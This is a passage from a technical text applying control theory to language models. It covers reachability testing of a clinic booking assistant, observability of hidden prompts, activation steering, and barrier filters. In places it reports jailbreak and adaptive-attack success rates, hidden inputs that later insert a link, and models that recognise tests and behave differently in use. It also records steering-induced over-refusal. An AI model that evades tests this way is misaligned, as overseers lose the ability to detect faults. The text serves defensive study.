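The number γ depends on the layer's weights, the passage and the maximum allowed length of a prompt token's vector. It contains a factor e^α, where α is an upper limit on the relevance score between a passage token and a prompt token. Suppose each vector has length √768, as after GPT-2's normalisation, each key has 64 numbers, and the query and key matrices don't lengthen any vector. Then α is 768/√64 = 96 and e^α is about 5 × 10^41. The theorem divides e^α by a similar sum of exponentials for the scores within the passage, so it rules nothing out unless those scores are close to their maximum. It also covers only one layer, and later layers can change the result.

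### Estimating what a dialogue can reach

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, extend the measurements to whole replies and several turns. One step is one turn of dialogue, the starting state is the opening text, and the inputs are the user's messages. The readout map might give each reply a formality score between 0 and 1. The method needs no access to the weights. It would also work with other inputs, such as the edits to a model's parameters or internal activations that Nosrati and colleagues describe, but the experiments use prompts. (The paper calls the latest reply the state, but computes the next one from the whole history. In Kalman's sense, the state is the conversation so far.)

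Text is discrete, so the replies can produce only a countable set of scores, and this alone might make a target of exactly one third unreachable. Cheng and colleagues therefore allow an error γ (unrelated to the γ for attention). With γ = 0.1, they divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins of width 0.1 and count a value as reached if some reply scores within 0.1 of it. Categories such as "even" and "odd" don't need this allowance. Their algorithm has four steps.

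1. Draw a starting state at random.
2. Draw the inputs at random, run the dialogue for the chosen number of turns, and record the measured value of the last reply.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are m dialogues from the same starting state. The recorded values, each widened by γ if they are continuous, form the estimated reachable set.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are k starting states. The values that belong to all k sets form the estimated controllable set.

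The first theorem gives the number of dialogues, m. If a bin comes up with probability at least p, all m dialogues miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one such bin is therefore at most N × (1 − p)^m. To keep this below a chosen failure rate δ, the tester needs

m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

and the theorem also requires m to be at least N. With ten bins and both p and δ at 0.05, m is 104. The argument assumes nothing about the model except that the dialogues are independent draws. Cheng and colleagues checked it on Gemma3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, by treating 10,000 scored replies as the truth and repeating the estimate 200 times. Samples of 104 met the promised 95%, and about 40 would have been enough.

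The second theorem gives the number of starting states, k. A value is α-controllable if at least a share 1 − α of starting states can reach it. A value that falls short of this turns up in all k sets with a probability below (1 − α)^k. The theorem requires

k ≥ ln(ε × δ_C) / ln(1 − α)

Here ε limits the error from wrongly included bins, and δ_C is the allowed chance of exceeding that limit when none of the k reachable sets has missed a bin. Each set also has a chance of at most δ of missing a bin, so the overall confidence is at least (1 − δ_C) × (1 − δ)^k.

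Cheng and colleagues add that their estimate never leaves out a controllable value. This is incorrect, because the estimate requires a value to be in the reachable set of every sampled starting state, which is much stricter than their definition. With α = 0.1, a value that 95% of starting states can reach counts as controllable, but the chance that 57 randomly drawn starting states all reach it is only 0.95^57, or about 5%. A single opening line from which the model fails to reach a value is enough to remove that value from the estimate.

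### What the tested models reached

In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models to write text with a formality score drawn at random between 0 and 1. A separate neural network scored each reply. If its score did not match the requested one, the next message gave both scores and said whether the text was too formal or too informal. Dialogues began with unrelated opening lines written by another model and lasted up to five turns.

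Without examples in the first message, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns, and all leaned towards formal text. With five examples of varying formality, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B didn't. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered more of the range after one turn with examples than after five turns of feedback without them, while SmolLM3-3B covered less.

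The table covers all four language tasks, with five examples and greedy decoding. Each entry is the share of the requested range that falls within the estimated controllable set.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | Not full | Full | Full |
| String of 1 to 10 characters | Below 80% | Below 80% | 80% |
| Average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
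| Even or odd number | Not full | Full | Not full |

Success at one task evidently doesn't predict success at another. SmolLM3-3B mostly gave an even or odd number when asked to, but it failed the last task. This is to be expected, because a few unlucky starting states can decide the test's result.

A model may also be able to produce a text that it doesn't produce on request. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some input could produce the requested formality values. A result of "not controllable" therefore applies only to these request and feedback templates.

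The feedback often made the models overshoot. In one dialogue, Qwen3-4B corrected itself well, scoring 12.27% and then 25.24% when asked for 25.65% formality. When asked for 96.31%, it scored between 99.6% and 99.8% four times in a row, although each message told it that the text was too formal, and its fifth reply repeated its second. These scores are within the tolerance of 0.1, so they count as a success, but the model wasn't converging on the target.

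Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the larger ones reached more of the formality range, but even the 14-billion model missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average. (The paper gives five turns for this comparison in its text and one in the plot's caption.) Cheng and colleagues compare this with an average error of 1/3 for scores drawn at random. A model that ignored the request and always wrote text of formality 0.5 would do better than random, with an average error of exactly 0.25. The correlation between requested and measured formality shows that the larger models do follow requests to some extent, but this can't be determined from the average error alone.

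Image generators had similar trouble. When prompts asked for 0 to 20 objects of a given kind, the best model, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects, although the median correlation between the number requested and the number produced was above 0.9. The models tended to put objects in the centre of the image, whatever position the prompt specified. FLUX-s and another model, SDXL, produced the whole range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. Cheng and colleagues call saturation "not controllable" in one place and these two models "theoretically controllable" in another.

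Both descriptions make sense because the algorithm records which values occur, not whether the request caused them. An assistant that ignored every request and booked one of ten slots at random would pass the test perfectly, because it would book each slot in about 10% of dialogues from every starting state. Control requires knowing which input leads to which output, so a useful test also has to compare the request with the result.

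### A test plan for ten appointment slots

The following plan and its arithmetic are the author's own, based on the two theorems. The clinic has ten free slots, and each is a bin. A starting state consists of a patient's notes and a first message. The inputs are a simulated patient's requests for one of the slots, chosen at random and worded in different ways. The readout map returns the slot booked in the calendar at the end of the dialogue. The clinic resets the calendar before each dialogue.

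With p = 0.05, the guarantee covers slots that the assistant books in at least 5% of dialogues. Each slot is requested in 10% of dialogues, so an assistant that books a slot in half of the dialogues where it is requested, and in no others, just meets this threshold. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and δ_C = 0.05, the clinic needs ln(0.0025)/ln(0.9) = 56.9 starting states, rounded up to 57. The failure rate for each reachable set still has to be determined.

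| Failure rate per reachable set | Dialogues per starting state | Dialogues in total | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 104 | 5,928 | 0.95 × 0.95^57, or about 5% |
| 0.001 | 180 | 10,260 | 0.95 × 0.999^57, or about 90% |

In the first row, each starting state has a 5% chance of failure, which seems reasonable for one state but leaves almost no guarantee across all 57. Cutting each set's failure rate by a factor of 50 takes only 73% more dialogues, because m grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. The software that Cheng and colleagues published searches for the combination of the two failure rates that needs the fewest dialogues. For an overall confidence of 95%, 61 starting states with 204 dialogues each are enough, or 12,444 dialogues in total.

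Besides the final list of slots, the clinic should record how many of the 57 starting states led to a booking for each slot. If 56 did, it would be useful to read the conversations from the remaining state next. The clinic should also record how often the assistant booked the slot the patient asked for, so that it can detect an assistant that books at random.

### Measuring several attributes at once

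Each added attribute multiplies the number of bins. If the clinic also measured attributes such as the reply's formality, length and reading difficulty, for a total of six independent attributes with ten bins each, there would be 10^6 bins. The first theorem requires at least as many dialogues as bins, so the clinic would need at least a million dialogues for each starting state, or 57 million for all 57 starting states.

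Even then, the guarantee would cover very little if p stayed at 0.05, since at most 20 combinations can each have a probability of 5% or more. To cover a million equally likely combinations, p would have to be one in a million, and the formula would give about 17 million dialogues per starting state.

Cheng and colleagues reply that the number of bins to cover depends on the intrinsic dimension of the reachable set, which is the number of directions in which the outputs vary. This is usually lower than the number of attributes because some attributes move together. For example, more formal outputs may also be longer and harder to read. If the six attributes effectively varied in only two directions, about 100 combinations would be enough. Independent attributes offer no such reduction, and a tester won't usually know the intrinsic dimension in advance. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that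 the method scales badly for complex reachable sets at high precision, and they recommend coarser categories, such as "safe" and "unsafe".

### Rare outputs and changed conditions

With only two categories, the formula gives 72 dialogues per starting state. But the clinic's unsafe outcomes are probably much rarer than 5%, and the guarantee doesn't cover outcomes rarer than p. If the assistant cancels another patient's appointment in 1 in 10,000 dialogues, the 180 dialogues from one starting state would miss this 98% of the time, and all 10,260 dialogues in the plan would miss it 36% of the time.

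If the fault appeared, the last step of the algorithm would probably delete it, because the controllable set contains only values reached from every starting state. This makes sense for a booking that the clinic wants to be always available. For harmful outcomes, the clinic should collect every outcome reached from at least one starting state. It would need about 30,000 dialogues without a wrongful cancellation to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

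Even that covers only inputs like those in the test. Cheng and colleagues describe a target missing from the estimate as unreachable with high probability, but the test shows only that it is rare under the chosen inputs. Someone trying to cause a wrongful cancellation would choose messages deliberately, not draw them at random from the clinic's simulator. Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts that lead a model to output very unlikely tokens, and found some that random sampling would almost never have produced.

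The guarantee also no longer holds if the starting states or the readout map change, as Cheng and colleagues make clear. An assistant with a year's worth of accumulated notes starts from a different state than one tested with short notes. A readout map that checks only the new booking won't detect that the assistant cancelled someone else's booking to make room. If a neural network does the scoring, the guarantee applies to that network's scores, including its mistakes.

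### Recovering the state from the text

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, present the first analysis of observability for language models, that is, of whether somebody can work out the state from the output. (By "feelings" they mean internal histories that the output doesn't reveal, and they say explicitly that they aren't suggesting that the models are sentient.)

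For a plain transformer whose software recalculates from the current window, the state is the token string in that window. After the model has written 10 tokens, an observer who has read them knows the last 10 entries of the window. Once the model has written as many tokens as the window holds, the observer knows the whole state, even without having seen the prompt. An observer who has seen the prompt knows the whole state from the start.

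The result no longer holds if the program keeps something in the context that the observer can't see. Liu and colleagues tested several kinds of hidden content on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B and counted how many hidden contents led to the same visible text. When they hid one token drawn from 100 candidates, the largest group of candidates that led to the same text contained 35% of them for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B, even after 100 tokens of output. They also tested a simple memory, which fed a summary of the model's last internal output back in as a hidden input. With 20 possible memory settings, the largest group contained about 80% of them for GPT-2 and 30% for LLaMA-2-7B.

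The observer's input also affects how much the outputs reveal. Liu and colleagues optimised the user's prompt to make the outputs for different hidden tokens as different as possible, which reduced the largest group to about 1% for GPT-2. Their optimised prompt consisted of arbitrary numbers that nobody could type, but ordinary questions can work in the same way. If the clinic wants to know what the assistant has stored about a patient, the reply to "Which rooms are suitable for me?" will reveal more than the reply to "Thank you".

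Two hidden inputs that have produced identical output so far may produce different output later. Liu and colleagues constructed a hidden input that made LLaMA-2-7B give the same explanation of language models for many tokens as it gave with a harmless hidden input, and then add a link to a website. At the clinic, two versions of a patient's notes could lead to the same replies for months, until she makes a request that depends on the line where they differ.

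The same reasoning applies to hidden chains of thought, although the experiments don't include any. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and the patient sees only the 60-token reply. If the program keeps the reasoning in the context, she can't see most of the text that determines what comes next, so she can't recover the state from what she reads. If the program deletes the reasoning after each reply, it can still affect later turns through the reply and through anything the assistant wrote in the notes or calendar. An engineer at the vendor who can see the complete log has more information than the patient, so anyone who claims that the assistant is observable has to specify the observer.

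Later work considers observers who can see more than text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely gives different internal vectors for different texts, and show that training preserves this property. They found no two texts with the same vectors in billions of comparisons on six models, and present an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from the vectors. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that recovery therefore has a single correct answer, and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

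*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the probabilities that a model gives for the next token. In theory, an observer who could read those probabilities exactly could work out a hidden prompt from them. This is consistent with the results on hidden prompts, where the observer saw only the chosen tokens. Suppose the probability that the next word is "Thursday" is 0.90 under one version of the standing instructions and 0.89 under another. With greedy decoding, the model prints "Thursday" every time under both versions. With random sampling, an observer would need about 7,500 replies from each version before the difference amounted to two standard errors. The proofs also treat the model's numbers as exact, but computers round them, so tiny differences can disappear.

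In models built from structured state-space layers, anyone with the weights, the starting state and the full text can recompute the hidden state. *Observability conditions for neural state-space models with eigenvalues* (2025) addresses the harder problem of inferring the starting state from the outputs when the system's equations are known. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) proposes a score for Mamba that measures how strongly each token influences all later outputs. Such a score could help an engineer check whether "I use a wheelchair" still affects the output after a long conversation, but it wouldn't show whether the model picks a suitable room as a result.

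For the clinic, improving what the staff can see is much easier than inferring the state from the tool's replies. The staff can measure parts of the state directly, without any theorems about transformers, by opening the notes, comparing the calendar with the copy the tool last read, and asking the vendor for the standing instructions and the model version.

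## Building feedback controllers around a model

A feedback controller needs a sensor, an actuator (the thing it can change) and a rule that connects the two. For the mass on its spring, these were the position sensor, the motor and a push of 0.08 newtons per centimetre. For a language model, the sensor is usually another trained network. The actuator can be the prompt, the numbers inside the model, or which tool requests the surrounding program allows. An actuator helps only if changing it can bring the model to the target.

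### Steering the model's activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and output. Activation steering modifies some of them as the model runs, without changing its weights.

The simplest constraint uses a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of one layer's activations, trained to predict an attribute such as toxicity. *LiSeCo* (2024) trains a probe for each layer and uses a formula to find the smallest change that keeps the activations in the permitted region. Suppose a layer has two activations, x and y, the probe's score is 3x + 4y, and scores up to 10 are permitted. At (2, 3) the score is 18, which is 8 too high. The smallest correction subtracts 8/25 × (3, 4) and gives (1.04, 1.72), where the score is exactly 10. The controller checks the score as the model generates text and changes nothing when the score is already low enough. It guarantees only the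 probe's score at that layer, so a toxic sentence that the probe scores at 9 goes through unchanged.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply the most common controller in industry, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. They treat the layers as time steps. At each layer they average the activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without it, and take the difference between the averages as the error. The correction is then

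correction = Kp × error + Ki × sum of earlier errors + Kd × change in error since the last layer

They show that several popular steering methods use only the proportional term, Kp × error. A purely proportional controller left the mass 1 centimetre off centre when somebody leaned on it, because the controller's push shrinks with the displacement. The integral term grows until the error is gone, and the derivative term damps the resulting overshoot.

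Suppose the error is a single number that starts at 1, and each layer passes on what remains after the correction and adds 0.1. With Kp = 0.5 alone, the error settles at 0.2. Adding Ki = 0.1 eventually removes this offset, but the error first swings to −0.16 at the seventh layer and is still −0.05 at the twelfth, the last layer of GPT-2 small. A guarantee about where the error eventually settles is therefore less useful in a network with few layers. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the integral term cancels the part of a disturbance that steering can counteract, if the gains are small enough relative to how much the layers amplify changes. They demonstrate this on a randomly initialised network of 150 layers and on the trained model Qwen2.5-3B.

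They also tested the method on 1,000 prompts from a dataset for studying toxic text. According to a classifier, the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.17% to 0.51% for Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% for Llama3-8B. The best earlier methods reached 0.68% and 1.21%. When a language model judged the steered models instead, the figures were higher, at 2.90% and 4.36%, so the measured toxicity depends heavily on the evaluator. Steering made the models modestly less useful. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 53.1% to 51.3% for Gemma2-2B and from 65.3% to 64.5% for Llama3-8B, and both models became slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

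Nguyen and colleagues call the design closed-loop, but they use feedback only to compute the corrections in advance, from an error averaged over training prompts. The model then gets the same corrections whatever a patient writes. The controller doesn't measure the activations during a conversation, so it can't adjust the corrections when an unusual message produces activations unlike those from the training prompts.

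### A barrier step with numbers

A control barrier function b is a score that is zero or positive in a safe set and negative outside it. The controller may choose any input that satisfies

rate of change of b ≥ −α × b

where α is a positive number. The state may approach the boundary, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. If α is 0.5 per step, a score of 0.8 can fall to 0.4, then 0.2 and then 0.1, but never to zero. Outside the safe set, b is negative and the condition forces it to rise.

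For a robot arm, b might be the distance to a wall. Nobody has such a formula for harmful text, so *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to compute b from the activations at layer 20. The training labels apply to whole replies, so every token of an unsafe reply counts as unsafe, even a harmless opening such as "Of course". When b is negative for a new token, the filter looks for the movement closest to the model's own that satisfies the condition.

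In the following example, which is the author's own, the activations are two numbers, x and y, and the learned score is b = 1 − x.

1. The activations were (0.4, 1.0) at the previous token, and the model computes (1.3, 1.5) for the new one. It has moved by (0.9, 0.5), and the score is now −0.3, so the filter intervenes.
2. The score falls by as much as x rises. The condition is therefore −(movement in x) − 0.3α ≥ 0. With α = 0.01, the value Tran and colleagues use, x has to fall by at least 0.003.
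3. The closest permitted movement is (−0.003, 0.5). It gives the activations (0.397, 1.5) and a score of 0.603.

Suppose that for questions about medication, replies become harmful at x = 0.3 instead of x = 1. The learned score is then 0.7 too high for these replies, so the true score after the correction is −0.097. The filter has satisfied its condition exactly, but the patient still gets a harmful answer. Tran and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on the learned barrier capturing the intended property. Their theorem is also local. It assumes the filter can move the activations freely for one small step, and it doesn't cover the text that later layers and tokens produce.

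Even so, the measured results are strong. The table gives the share of attacks that got a harmful reply, before and after steering. SaP, the closest earlier method, uses linear constraints.

| Model | Nine known attack methods | The same nine with SaP | Adaptive attack | School mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 8.0% | 70% → 53% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 23.9% | 74% → 20% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
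| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 6.9% | 72% → 2% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 5.4% | 62% → 25% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The nine methods also supplied the training data, although the test used different harmful requests. The adaptive attack, which optimises its prompts against the defended model, appeared only in the test, and it succeeded far more often on three of the four models. (The figure for Gemma is also very uncertain, with a spread of 23 points over five runs.)

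Steering cut Qwen2-1.5B's mathematics score by almost half, although Tran and colleagues report that the method preserves usefulness. A setting ten times gentler didn't restore the score. With α = 1, the same model refused 77% of the prompts in a test of excessive refusal, compared with 28% without steering. Tran and colleagues judged the replies with a classifier that they also cite as a source of training labels. If it did supply the labels, neither the barrier nor the test would account for harm that it fails to detect.

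The filter takes 2.4 milliseconds for each token it steers, compared with 191 for SaP. It can also combine barriers. Tran and colleagues trained one for each of 14 categories of harm and merged them into a smooth score that never exceeds the lowest of the 14. On Qwen2-1.5B, a single barrier reduced the share of harmful replies from 22.8% to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%.

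### Keeping a distance from the boundary

An ordinary barrier lets the score come arbitrarily close to zero, where a small error can push it past zero. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a barrier with a Lyapunov function that grows without limit as the score approaches a chosen margin.

The paper treats the depth of an idealised transformer as continuous time. The filter measures the toxicity of the last token's vector and changes the first token's vector, which influences the last one through attention. The effect is indirect, just as a force changes a mass's velocity first and its position only afterwards. The clearance is a threshold minus the toxicity score. In the simulation, the threshold is 0.5, the margin is 0.1 and the target clearance is 0.3. With these values, the formula requires a clearance of 0.2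 to grow at a rate of at least 0.115 per unit of time, and allows a clearance of 0.4 to shrink at a rate of up to 0.28.

The theorem guarantees the clearance never falls below its starting value or the target, whichever is lower. It assumes that the filter acts continuously and with unlimited strength, that the clearance isn't shrinking too fast at the start, and that the vectors stay in a region where the filter can influence the score. Because depth stands for time, the guarantee covers only a single pass through the layers, not a growing conversation.

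Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a toy transformer with two tokens and make no claims about deployed models. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the toxicity threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier filter. Two runs still violated the margin, probably because the program acts at intervals rather than continuously. The new filter used about 56 times as much control effort as the ordinary one. When an adversary disturbed the input by up to 0.1, runs crossed the threshold 18% of the time with the new filter and 55% with the ordinary one. At 0.2, the figures were 65% and 78%.

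The filter needs a smooth classifier, so an engineer may have to replace the real one with an approximation. The theorem accounts precisely for the resulting error in the score. If the two classifiers' scores can differ by up to η, a margin of 0.1 shrinks to 0.1 − η. An η of 0.04 leaves a margin of 0.06, and an η of 0.15 leaves no guarantee. The theorem does not cover the real classifier's mistakes about what is toxic.

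### Predicting consequences before acting

A predictive safety filter simulates the effect of a proposed action and allows it only if a safe way to continue would remain. Suppose the mass must never go beyond 10 centimetres and the motor can exert at most 0.1 newtons. The mass is at 8 centimetres, moving outwards at 12 centimetres per second, when another program requests an outward push of 0.1 newtons. If the motor pushes outwards for one step and then pulls inwards as hard as it can, the next three positions are 9.2, 9.98 and 10.24 centimetres, so the filter rejects the push. If the motor pulls inwards immediately, the positions are 9.2, 9.78 and 9.90 centimetres, and the mass then turns back.

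The filter measures the current state and can act by replacing the proposed action. If a safe continuation exists at the start and the equations are accurate, the filter can always keep one available.

The clinic can use this design for bookings, because a program can simulate the calendar exactly. Before carrying out a tool request, the program can apply it to a copy of the calendar and check that every patient with a confirmed appointment still has one. It can't check free text this way.

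Safety filters suit robots that take instructions through a language model better than they suit chatbots, because much of the danger from a robot is physical. The language model can turn "bring the trolley to room 4" into a path, while a separate filter measures the distance to people with a laser scanner and stops the robot when it gets too close. The filter works regardless of what the language model wrote, as long as the scanner detects the person and the brakes work. It would not prevent errors unrelated to distance, such as delivering the wrong medicine.

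That protection weakens if the language model also writes the safety rule. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), a language model writes barrier functions that keep a simulated car in its lane. Of the four printed examples, three are positive near the centre of the lane and fall to zero at the permitted limit. The fourth, exp(−|error|/limit) − 1, is negative everywhere except at the exact centre, so it would classify almost every position as unsafe. It may be a misprint, since the paper reports that the car followed the same path whichever barrier it used. An engineer can find such a mistake in a one-line formula by checking two points, but nobody can check a trained network that way.

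### AI agents inside control loops

In most of the designs so far, the language model was the plant. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) studies agents that are part of the controller, for example in a vehicle. It defines agency as the authority to change the controller while it is running. A thermostat with a fixed rule is therefore autonomous but has no agency. The paper distinguishes five levels of agency, each including the powers of those below it.

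| Level | What the agent can change while running | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, since it follows a fixed rule | Fixed |
| 2 | Its memory and the controller's parameters | Time-varying |
| 3 | Which ready-made controller or tool is in use | Switched |
| 4 | How the parts are connected, for instance by adding a planner | Hybrid |
| 5 | The goals and the design of the controller | Hybrid, with changing goals |

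The clinic's assistant is at level 2 because of its notes, and at level 3 if it chooses between tools.

These powers interact with delay, which can make even a fixed controller fail. In a calculation by the author, the controller that pushes the mass back with 0.08 newtons per centimetre still works when its position readings are 0.3 seconds old. At 0.4 seconds, the swings grow because the controller often keeps pushing in the same direction after the mass has crossed the centre, which drives the mass outwards.

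Eslami and Yu start from a Lyapunov function that decays at a rate γ as long as the agent changes nothing. If the agent adapts parameters at speed ρ, the function can rise by up to L × ρ, where L measures its sensitivity to the parameters. A total delay of τ for measuring, reasoning and calling tools costs another β × τ. Each controller has its own Lyapunov function, so a switch can multiply the value by up to ν. If switches are T seconds apart on average, this costs ln(ν)/T. What remains is the stability margin:

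margin = γ − L × ρ − β × τ − ln(ν)/T

Levels 4 and 5 subtract similar terms for rebuilding the controller and revising its goals. If the margin is positive, every disturbance dies out exponentially.

Their main example switches between two linear controllers, with γ = 0.609, L = 0.8, β = 2.5 and ν = 2.2. With slow adaptation (ρ = 0.15), a delay of 0.03 seconds and 4 seconds between switches, the margin is

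0.609 − 0.120 − 0.075 − 0.197 = 0.217

and the simulated system settles. With ρ = 3.5, a delay of 0.2 seconds and 0.4 seconds between switches, the margin is −4.662 and the system diverges.

With these constants and no adaptation, the agent has to wait at least 1.3 seconds between switches if there is no delay, and 2.2 seconds if the delay is 0.1 seconds. Beyond a delay of 0.24 seconds, no waiting time satisfies the theorem's conditions. A language model that takes one second to answer would have a delay about four times that limit.

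However, the positive margin in the example is doubtful. Eslami and Yu take the decay rate of 0.609 from the second controller's equations without the delayed-feedback term. With the matrices as printed, including that term at zero delay lowers the slowest decay rate to about 0.10 and the margin to −0.29. The simulated system still settled, which is possible because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The example therefore shows how to calculate the margin but doesn't confirm the guarantee.

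Applying the theorem to the clinic would also be hard because it requires the agent's memory to return to a fixed reference value along with everything else, but a note such as "needs step-free access" should stay in memory. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants are difficult to establish for language models, and they leave misunderstandings of language out of the analysis.

### Alignment during continued learning

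Training can also be a feedback loop. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's replies, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model so that its replies score well with the second network. Nosrati and colleagues describe the model as the plant, the human feedback as the signal and the learning algorithm as the controller. If the model's weights are fixed after training, this loop stops when training ends.

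Some alignment researchers argue that feedback correction should continue for as long as a model keeps learning or helps to build its successors. Small errors in its values could grow from one round to the next, so no initial training would be precise enough. They compare this to sending a spacecraft to Mars, where a perfect launch angle is impossible but small corrections along the way are enough. After each round of learning, developers would use behavioural tests and analysis of the model's activations to measure how far it has moved from the intended behaviour. They would then correct the drift with further training or steering. Developers can pause the model between rounds, which removes the delay that makes many physical systems hard to control. They wouldn't need a full theory of how the model changes, provided that their corrections reliably push in the right direction.

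The main objection to feedback control is that a model's relevant properties may change suddenly. A spacecraft drifts off course gradually, but one round of learning could give a model a new ability that changes how it acts on everything it learned before. Critics add that nobody has defined the target precisely or can measure how far a model is from it. If somebody could do both, ordinary training might already be enough.

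Suppose a model's deviation grows by 50% in each round, and developers can then remove up to 1 unit. A deviation of 1.8 falls to 1.7, then 1.55, then about 1.3, and soon disappears. A deviation of 3 grows to 3.5, then 4.25, then about 5.4. The developers can eliminate any deviation below 2 units, but they can't stop a larger one from growing. If a single jump carries the model past 2 units, they can't correct it afterwards, however well they handled the earlier rounds.

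Supporters of feedback can reply that jumps are a standard part of control theory, as in the switching term above, and that software is easier to restore than a spacecraft. Developers can keep a copy of the last version that passed its tests, make each round small, and go back to the copy if something goes wrong. They then only need to detect a jump before the new version does damage.

The critics' best answer is that tests may fail to detect a dangerous model. A model might behave well only because it is not yet capable enough to gain from behaving badly, in which case earlier tests would give no warning of the change. A model that can recognise a test could also pass it and behave differently in use, and repeated correction would make it better at passing. In control terms, the dangerous part of the model's state would not be observable from the tests.

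The critics have the stronger position here, because reverting to an earlier copy of the model depends on a sensor that nobody has validated for this purpose. Developers can measure part of the problem by training a known fault into a copy of the model and checking whether evaluators who don't know about the fault find it. If the evaluators find 6 out of 20 such faults, the proposed controller would miss most faults of that kind.

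### Judging a controller

Suppose a vendor offers the clinic a filter that reads patients' messages and passes possible emergencies to a nurse. The clinic can check four things before relying on it.

1. **What the filter senses.** It reads words, so it may miss a patient with a heart problem who writes only that she feels odd. A nurse should read a random sample of the messages that the filter let through. If none of 300 is an emergency, the clinic can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such messages are.
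2. **How late the correction comes.** The clinic should time the whole path from the patient's message to the nurse's call. A classifier that answers in 2 milliseconds is little help if the nurse reads the flagged messages at the end of the day.
3. **What happens outside the training data.** The vendor should leave out whole kinds of message from training, such as messages in another language, and test the filter on those. On Ministral-8B, the barrier filter let through 0.8% of attacks by familiar methods and 20% by the unfamiliar one. The clinic also needs a rule for messages unlike any in the training data, such as always sending them to the nurse.
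4. **Who set the threshold.** Tran and colleagues chose α = 0.01 because it gave a good balance on the same measures that they report, so the results may be somewhat flattering. For the clinic, suppose that 5 out of 1,000 daily messages are emergencies. One threshold might catch 4 of them and flag 20 other messages, while a lower one catches all 5 and flags 150. Choosing between them means weighing a missed emergency against several hours of a nurse's time every day. A doctor who knows the patients and the staffing should make that choice, but if the clinic keeps the default setting, the vendor's engineers have already made it.

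## Analysing hazards in the organisation around the model

A nurse who reads flagged messages and a vendor who answers complaints both affect what happens to the clinic's patients. Nobody can write state equations for them, but systems theory can still describe who can change what, and what information each of them gets back. That description is enough to find some faults. For example, if the receptionist and the assistant both write to the calendar, and neither sees the other's latest bookings, they can fill the same slot twice. An analyst can conclude this from a diagram, without predicting how either of them behaves.

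### Accidents as failures of control

Traditional hazard analysis looks for parts that can fail and for chains of events that lead from a failure to an accident. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and the tank bursts. Engineers estimate how likely each failure is and combine the estimates. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that this works only if the parts act independently and behave the same way alone as they do together.

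In one of their examples, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars onto ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, all of which worked as their designers intended. The ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks had cleared the decks.

Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, therefore treats accidents as failures of control. In her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a system is safe as long as its controllers enforce certain constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A controller can be a program, a person or a government agency. Each has a process model (its information or beliefs about the process it controls) and a control algorithm (its way of choosing actions). In state-space terms, the process model is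 an estimate of the plant's state, together with assumptions about how that state changes. Leveson and Thomas interpret the three terms of a PID controller as beliefs about the plant's dynamics.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses a spacecraft lander to show how a wrong process model can cause an accident. When the lander unfolded its legs, the vibration produced a false touchdown signal. The software recorded that the craft was on the ground and shut down the engines. Leveson and Thomas describe the case of the Mars Polar Lander, whose engines shut down 40 metres above the surface.

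### The clinic's assistant in four steps

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding such problems in advance. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, and looks for unsafe control actions and then for scenarios that could cause them.

**Losses and hazards.** A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. It should be something the clinic can influence, which is also how Leveson and Thomas suggest choosing the system's boundary. For the clinic, one of each might be:

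- Loss: a patient's illness gets worse because she did not see a doctor in time.
- Hazard: the clinic has confirmed an appointment that cannot go ahead.

The hazard often does no lasting harm. A patient who came for a routine check-up may get another slot ten minutes later. In the worst case, the patient is seriously ill and the next free slot is in three weeks. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that every appointment the clinic confirms must be able to go ahead. If one cannot, a second constraint requires the clinic to notice and tell the patient before she travels.

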